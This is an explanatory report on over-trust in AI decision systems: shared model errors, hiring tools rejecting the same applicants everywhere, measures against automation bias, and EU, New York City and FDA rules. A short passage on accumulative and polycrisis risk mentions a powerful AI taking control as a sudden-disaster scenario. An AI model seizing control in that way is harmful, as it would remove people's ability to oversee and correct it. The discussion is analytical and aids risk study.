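Tieman and Markou compared each pair of models' writing on unrelated open-ended prompts, measuring similarity by how well a computer could compress the two models' answers together. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors. A buyer who found that two models' answers made different points would therefore have little reason to expect different mistakes. The researchers have not yet tested whether combining dissimilar models gives more reliable results.

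Shared errors reduce the value of asking a second system. Suppose two systems each get 8% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree. If half of each system's errors are shared, this falls to 96%, and if all are shared, it falls to 92%, the same as one system alone. A user who treats agreement as confirmation would over-trust the answer in the last two cases.

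In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of the shortfall comes from giving weaker models an equal vote, but if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

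A model's high confidence may not help users spot the shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The test is too small to show how common this is.

All these figures come from exam-style questions, which have fixed options and one official answer. They are weaker evidence about triage or grid control, where systems receive different local data and may not use language models at all.

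### Rejected by every employer

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues found it in the pymetrics data. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. If it had recommended rejecting 42% of applicants for each position independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

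That comparison exaggerates the effect of shared software, because some jobs were harder to get and some applicants may have suited none of the jobs they applied for. Few people were affected, since applicants applied for only 1.24 jobs on average. The researchers also calculated how every applicant would have scored for every job, and found that each would have been recommended for at least one. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

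One rejection could lead to another in at least two ways. Some employers used the same model, so if it rejected an applicant at one company, it would also reject them at the others. Pymetrics also kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. Someone who played badly because they were ill could be judged on that result by several employers during that time.

Kim and colleagues simulated the same problem with language models. Twenty companies with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each company ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, and if all the companies shared one ranking, 75% would get none. When each company picked a language model at random from a group of 20, about 20% got none. This shows that a variety of models can still reject many of the same people, though the 20% is not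 an error rate because some of those people were probably unsuitable.

Philosophers disagree about whether being rejected everywhere is a distinct wrong or just several ordinary rejections. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that it is a distinct wrong. One unfair rejection may matter little if the next employer judges differently, but a shared algorithm can remove that second chance. They think shutting people out this way is wrong even if those people share no race, sex or other social group, so employers could wrong them by using an algorithm that passes every test for discrimination.

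In later work, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably object to the system if an easy alternative would spare them without shutting out someone else every time instead. She suggests that employers add some randomness to screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past screening is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some applicants are better qualified.

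### Would a variety of tools do less harm?

Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 90 companies each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people will be left without work whether the companies use one algorithm or 90. A company whose first choice has taken another job will hire someone further down the list, so an applicant rejected by one company may still be hired by another. Using different algorithms can also shut out good applicants. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second could end up without a job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

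This is a strong reply to the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but a weaker one to the concern that the same people lose every time. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent algorithm would change its ranking as people gained experience or qualifications. The pymetrics system could not do this for 330 days because it reused the old game results. It also rejected applicants below a fixed score instead of ranking them so that a company could move down the list.

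Some applicants benefit when companies share a hiring model. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every company used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of making many applications. Under a shared model, applicants to 30 companies were about twice as likely to find work as applicants to one, compared with seven times as likely when companies ranked people at random. Someone with little time to apply may therefore do better under a shared model.

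Human errors are also correlated. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with a foreign accent. But when Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, they found that applicants were rejected everywhere almost exactly as often as they would be if the decisions were independent. The applicants were invented and may have differed less from one another than real ones do, so this does not prove that human recruiters judge independently, but it suggests that the pattern in the pymetrics data is not typical of hiring.

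An algorithm could also combine the judgements that different companies now make separately. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 applicants, in which companies did better with separate rankings than with one equally accurate shared ranking. The companies did best with a shared ranking based on the average of the separate ones. This might be expensive, because somebody would still have to make all the separate assessments. Averaging would also help little if the tools shared most of their errors.

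Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that if a shared tool underrates a group of applicants, no company will hire them and discover the mistake. With separate tools, at least one company might give them a chance. In their simulations, separate tools discovered good options more often than an equally accurate shared tool. The problem is limited in hiring because companies cannot all employ the applicants the tool favours. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and this limit may not apply there, since every hospital can dismiss the same symptom.

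A system may also replace human errors that do more harm than its own. In the earlier illustration, it cut errors from 1,500 to 824 in every 10,000 decisions. But if the 1,500 were spread among many people and the 824 kept falling on the same few, those few could still be worse off. However, one company can correct a shared error everywhere at once, while correcting the human errors would require thousands of recruiters to change their habits one by one.

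### Could the damage spread and last?

Some philosophers argue that many limited harms from AI could together cause a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with a sudden disaster, such as a powerful AI taking control. In her account, smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse. She supports this with ideas from systems analysis and an openly speculative story about the year 2040.

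Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the related argument that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms make one another worse, and that the combined damage becomes catastrophic. He discusses harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment rather than over-trust in particular, but one of his points about accidents applies directly to it. An AI system could make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents if many other systems depend on it.

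Bales argues that harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust hospitals and governments, as Covid did in the UK at its peak. Wealthy people who can buy protection may have little reason to fix the problem, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on what the problem is.

The same mechanism could turn a constant flow of errors into a growing backlog. Suppose over-trust produces 1,000 hidden errors a year, such as wrong stock records and missed diagnoses, and organisations find and correct half of all outstanding errors each year. The backlog left after each year's corrections levels off at 1,000. If an emergency takes staff away and organisations correct only 10% a year, the backlog will climb towards 9,000, even though the systems are no less accurate.

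For over-trust to cause lasting damage across society, several things would have to happen, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People follow wrong outputs they could have recognised | Good evidence from experiments, less from real work |
| Some of the resulting errors stay hidden | Clear examples, but the total is unknown |
| Different organisations make the same errors | Good for language models on tests, some from one hiring vendor |
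| Reliance weakens the skills and data needed for correction | Mixed |
| Errors in one sector reduce another's ability to cope | Plausible, but conjecture for over-trust |
| The damage becomes too great to reverse | Conjecture |

During a heatwave, a forecast that underestimated electricity demand could contribute to a power cut, which would send more patients to hospitals whose software had ordered supplies for a normal week. Each organisation might have coped with its own error, but not with everyone's at once. This scenario is plausible, but that is not evidence that such failures are likely. Each uncertain step also makes the whole chain less likely. If the last two steps each had a one in ten chance, with the second chance assuming the first step had happened, both would happen one time in a hundred.

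Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he chooses to focus on how things could go wrong. He acknowledges that harms can also interact in helpful ways, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The 2003 blackout may have had a similar effect, since the grid's reliability standards became mandatory afterward. A thousand wrong rejections or late diagnoses would not put that pressure on anyone to act if nobody connected them to software.

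## What reduces over-trust and what detects unrecorded harm

The measures that best reduce over-trust get people to form their own judgement before they see the system's output, or make that output easier to check. General warnings and training help less. None of these measures reveals the errors an organisation has already missed, so the organisation also has to check a sample of the outputs that everyone accepted.

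### Judging before seeing the advice

A triage nurse who has to enter her own urgency level before seeing the system's suggestion must think the case through, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the few measures that have improved how well people rely on AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

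A trial found no overall advantage in having doctors judge a case before consulting AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of each case or only after writing down their own answers. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, but the 3-point difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

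GPT-4 alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors who kept their first answers often scored lower as a result. The trial shows a risk of under-reliance when the advice is good. It provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers did not compare how the two groups responded to wrong advice. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

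The transcripts also suggested that the AI's opinion was not independent of the doctor's. The AI received the doctor's answers together with the case and seemed to adjust its answer towards them, although it had instructions to analyse the case separately first. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still follow bad advice. The pathology experts described earlier did so on images they had already judged correctly. But judging first leaves a record of what the person thought, which lets the organisation distinguish over-reliance from mistakes the person would have made anyway. A department that cannot spare a minute for every patient could ask for a first judgement in one case out of twenty.

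### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence score for each case could help users decide which outputs to check. In the earlier example of a system that does worse than a nurse for one patient in ten, an accurate score would let her identify which patients to judge herself.

Experiments have been less encouraging. In the study they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis found no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, the assistant gave doctors a confidence figure that matched its accuracy, but high trust still led doctors to accept more of its wrong diagnoses.

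Language models cannot yet express their uncertainty reliably, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. A confidence score like that is quick to read, but it can make over-trust worse. An organisation should compare a system's stated confidence with its results on local cases before showing the score to staff.

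### Explanations

The effect of an explanation depends heavily on its form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The participants were 101 US radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

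The researchers randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. Another 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% range) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
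|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 points above the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points above the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. They suggest that the list has the opposite effect because it looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

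The figures support that conclusion only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw a diagnosis alone. They also followed 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning. This suggests that many did not check the reasoning closely, though some may have recognised the right answer from the scan.

Better advice explains part of the gain, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That comparison may understate the benefit because it excludes cases where the format affected whether GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 also made its mistakes on different cases in each format,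 and the researchers did not record what each radiologist would have answered alone. The share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed in each format is therefore only a rough measure of over-reliance.

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance only when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch, according to a summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI software auditors. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes. Tracing a way through a large maze is slow, but if the AI highlights its route, people can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. The explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could check the answer.

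An explanation that does not help people check an AI's answer can simply make the answer more persuasive. If a hiring tool flags a missing licence and shows the relevant part of the résumé, a recruiter can check the claim in seconds. But to judge a comment such as "shows limited leadership potential", the recruiter has to read the whole application. Pictures can have the same weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the loss.

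Citations can mislead, even though they look easy to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions on skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers but led them to abandon 23 right ones.

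The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, and a physician who found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Although relying on supporting sources failed badly in these cases, it was sensible in general, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others.

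Srinivasan and Thomason tried matching the explanation to the user's trust. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which cut over-reliance in those cases by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons in favour of its answer, which cut under-reliance by 13% to 31%. Showing supporting explanations all the time made doctors less accurate. The medical tests had only 20 doctors in each group. Users must also report their trust after every case, because the researchers could not estimate it well from users' behaviour.

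### Pauses and extra effort

A pause before users can accept an output gives them time to think about it. In another of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason made users with high trust wait ten seconds, and over-reliance fell. The users were laypeople answering school science questions, so the result may not carry over to professionals. Showing users with low trust a ten-second "AI is thinking" message did not make them accept more good advice.

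A ten-second pause per patient would add about 33 minutes a week for a nurse who triages 200 patients in that time. For the British retailer that produced 26,000 forecasts a week, the same pause per forecast would add 72 hours. A company that size would have to limit the pauses to a small share of orders, such as unusually large ones or those for products that have suddenly stopped selling.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A hospital that asks for a written reason only when a nurse overrides the system likewise makes overriding more work than agreeing. It could remove this difference by asking for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the nurse agreed.

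### Training, planted errors and practice

Training works best when people experience the system's failures for themselves. The 20-hour course on AI in the Pakistani trial did not stop doctors from following flawed advice. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience rare failures while they learned to run a simulated industrial process. These participants later checked the automated advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants.

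Seeing failures can also make people trust a system too little. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the conditions that worsened people's reliance. Good training would show both where the system fails and where it succeeds. Planners might practise on products with wrong stock records as well as on ordinary weeks when the forecast is reliable.

Some organisations plant errors during normal work. Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. Planted errors keep people alert to problems they seldom meet. They also let the organisation measure the share of errors that users notice, which is otherwise hard to observe.

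Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong outputs and staff notice 10 of them, or 20%. If staff also report errors in 1.6% of ordinary outputs, the true error rate is about 1.6 ÷ 0.20 = 8%, as in the earlier illustration. With only 50 planted errors, the share of errors staff generally notice could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, so the true error rate could be between about 5% and 14%. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. A triage department should use invented patients or past cases, since a planted error that nobody withdrew in time could harm a patient.

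Regular practice without AI helps people keep their skills and need not reduce accuracy much. In the earlier illustration, switching the system off for one decision in twenty would allow about 34 of the 676 errors it prevents in every 10,000 decisions. Practising on past cases or in a simulator avoids those errors. So does having people form their own judgement before seeing the advice in one case out of twenty, since they still see it before deciding. How much practice people need is unknown, and the mixed results on endoscopists suggest that it varies.

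### Why counting overrides is not enough

A low override rate can mean that the system is seldom wrong, though managers may take it as proof that staff approve everything without thinking. If two hospitals each review 1,000 outputs and override 20, one may have an accurate system while the other has staff who approve its errors.

| Illustration: 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors left |
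|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 18 | 2 | 184 |

Staff at hospitals A and B each override 20 of their AI system's 1,000 outputs, a rate of 2%. Staff at hospital A catch nine in ten of the system's errors, while staff at hospital B catch fewer than one in ten. A 5% override target would push staff at hospital A to reject good advice. To tell the two hospitals apart, someone has to find out how many of the 980 outputs accepted at each were wrong.

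### Finding errors among accepted outputs

Before staff start using a system, an organisation can run it silently, recording its outputs without showing them to anyone, and then compare them with what happened. This shows how accurate the system is on local cases, how accurate staff are without it, and on which kinds of case they disagree. A silent run could have exposed the Epic Sepsis Model's missed cases before any nurse came to depend on its alerts.

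The main drawback of a silent run is delay, which harms patients if the system turns out to be good. A silent run also cannot show how people will react to the outputs, and a major update to the system requires a new one. In hiring, a silent run does not solve the problem of selective labels.

Once a system is in use, random review is the most direct way to find the cases it wrongly dismissed. Suppose a hospital's system has given 10,000 cases a low priority, and 2% of them were urgent. If the hospital picks 300 of the 10,000 at random and investigates them properly, it should find about 6 urgent cases (300 × 0.02). The number would vary by chance, but it would fall between 2 and 11 in about 95% of such reviews.

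The hospital does not know the true rate, so it has to reason backwards from what it finds.

| Illustration: misses found in 300 cases | Best estimate of the true rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 11 | 3.7% | 1.8% to 6.5% |

Six misses would imply about 200 among the 10,000 cases, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. This estimate is imprecise but far more informative than an empty complaints file. Detecting rarer misses takes a bigger sample. In the earlier example, the system missed 5 cases among the 860 it had not flagged, or 0.6%. At that rate, a review of 300 cases would find no misses about 17% of the time, and the hospital would need to review about 1,000 cases to expect six.

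The sample must be random, because staff who choose cases that look suspicious will not learn how common misses are. Reviewers should not see the system's score, which could sway them as it swayed the person who first handled the case. At ten minutes a case, 300 reviews would take 50 hours. A shop could do an equivalent check in less time by counting 300 products that its software lists as in stock. An employer can have recruiters read 300 rejected applications, but that shows only whom the recruiters would have interviewed. To learn who would have done the job well, the employer has to hire a few of the rejected applicants.

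### Comparing groups

Randomised deployment can measure a system's total effect, including harm that nobody reports. An organisation gives the system to some clinics, shifts or planners, chosen at random, and compares their results with those of the rest. Detecting a small harm takes a large trial. If a system raised missed cases from 5 to 7 in every 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A hospital that introduces a system in stages can get some of this evidence with little extra effort by choosing at random which wards go first.

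A trial can also test directly for signs of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A computer program used to identify those doctors from their notes did little better than chance. This is good evidence that doctors did not routinely copy the chatbot, but the test could easily miss a few serious mistakes that they copied.

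Subgroup audits compare error or selection rates between groups, which can reveal harm that an average hides, but they are unreliable when the groups are small. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the usual 80% threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An audit that pools jobs to get larger numbers can hide opposite biases in different jobs, as in the study of 4 million applications. Auditors therefore need to examine each kind of job over a long period.

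Near-miss reports cover errors that somebody caught before they did harm. They cost little and show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, but not how many. In the earlier illustration, even if people reported every override, 640 of the system's 800 errors would be missing, and more than half of the reports would be false. Near-miss reports are most useful for deciding which cases to review next.

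### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to be aware of automation bias. The Act is apparently the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention the bias.

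One can reasonably argue that a provider can only enable awareness, because it does not control how many patients a nurse sees in an hour, how tired she is, whether her manager punishes overrides or what she thinks. Researchers also disagree about which remedies work, so a law requiring a particular one might soon be out of date.

Laux and Ruschemeier reply that the provider controls the screen and the instructions, and that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that the duty should therefore include measures that make the bias less likely, and that deployers should share it. The experiments support requiring such measures. Radiologists followed far more wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses than when it gave one, and the provider chooses that format. The Pakistani trial also suggests that being aware of the bias gives little protection against it.

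Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a stronger duty might lead providers to encourage users to reject outputs too often, because the law names over-reliance but not under-reliance. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research, because regulators can update standards more easily than the law.

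They also point to a gap in Article 6(3), which lets a provider decide for itself that a system is not high-risk if, for example, it supports but does not replace a human assessment. Automation bias can still give such a system great influence. However, the exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so most tools that score job applicants probably remain high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring, emergency patient triage and safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, they are due to apply from 2 August 2028.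 Ordinary stock ordering is not on the high-risk list.

### New York City's audits

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, does not cover age or disability, and does not require anyone to check whether rejected applicants were suitable.

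The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city barely enforced the law. The responsible city department received only two complaints in the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's auditors phoned the city's helpline to test the complaints system, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

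Two complaints are therefore almost no evidence of how much harm the tools do. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and those who suspect it may not complain to the right office. Employers have also rarely published audit summaries. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found summaries from 18.

Many of the others may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Yet participants in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed the AI even when it was severely biased, although they were free to ignore it.

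### The FDA's position

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can check the reasons for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its reading of the law in its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the 2022 version, the FDA had expected exempt software to offer several options.

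The FDA still treats some urgent uses differently, such as alarms for sepsis or stroke, because a doctor may have no time to check the reasons. This fits the evidence that checking has to be practical. But the exemption also relies on professionals to check recommendations well when they can. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could read the AI's sources but still often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

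Exemption also affects which incidents are recorded, because manufacturers do not have to report serious incidents involving software that is not a device. The radiology experiment suggests that a single recommendation may well be safer than a list of five, but if it is not, the FDA's incident database is unlikely to show that.

### Is a human in the process enough?

All three sets of rules give weight to having a person who could overrule the system. That person often helps. In the skin disease study, physicians who started with the right answer resisted wrong AI advice 65% of the time. But in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestions were wrong. At ETS, agreement between two reviewers made doubtful results look more reliable.

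Requiring human review is therefore not enough. Reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they have information the system lacks, enough time to use it, permission to disagree with the system and some way of learning whether their judgment or its output was right. A grid engineer with an independent calculation of the line flows may have all four, but a recruiter who sees only the top of a ranked list has none of them for the applicants further down.

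In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law, even if a lender formally makes the final decision, when that decision depends heavily on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions in this sense.

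Regulators could instead ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors. A provider would give typical users a mix of right and wrong outputs and report what share of each they followed. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard" but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. But testing a widely used product need not be expensive. The Pakistani trial took 55 hours of doctors' time, which is little when spread across hundreds of hospitals.
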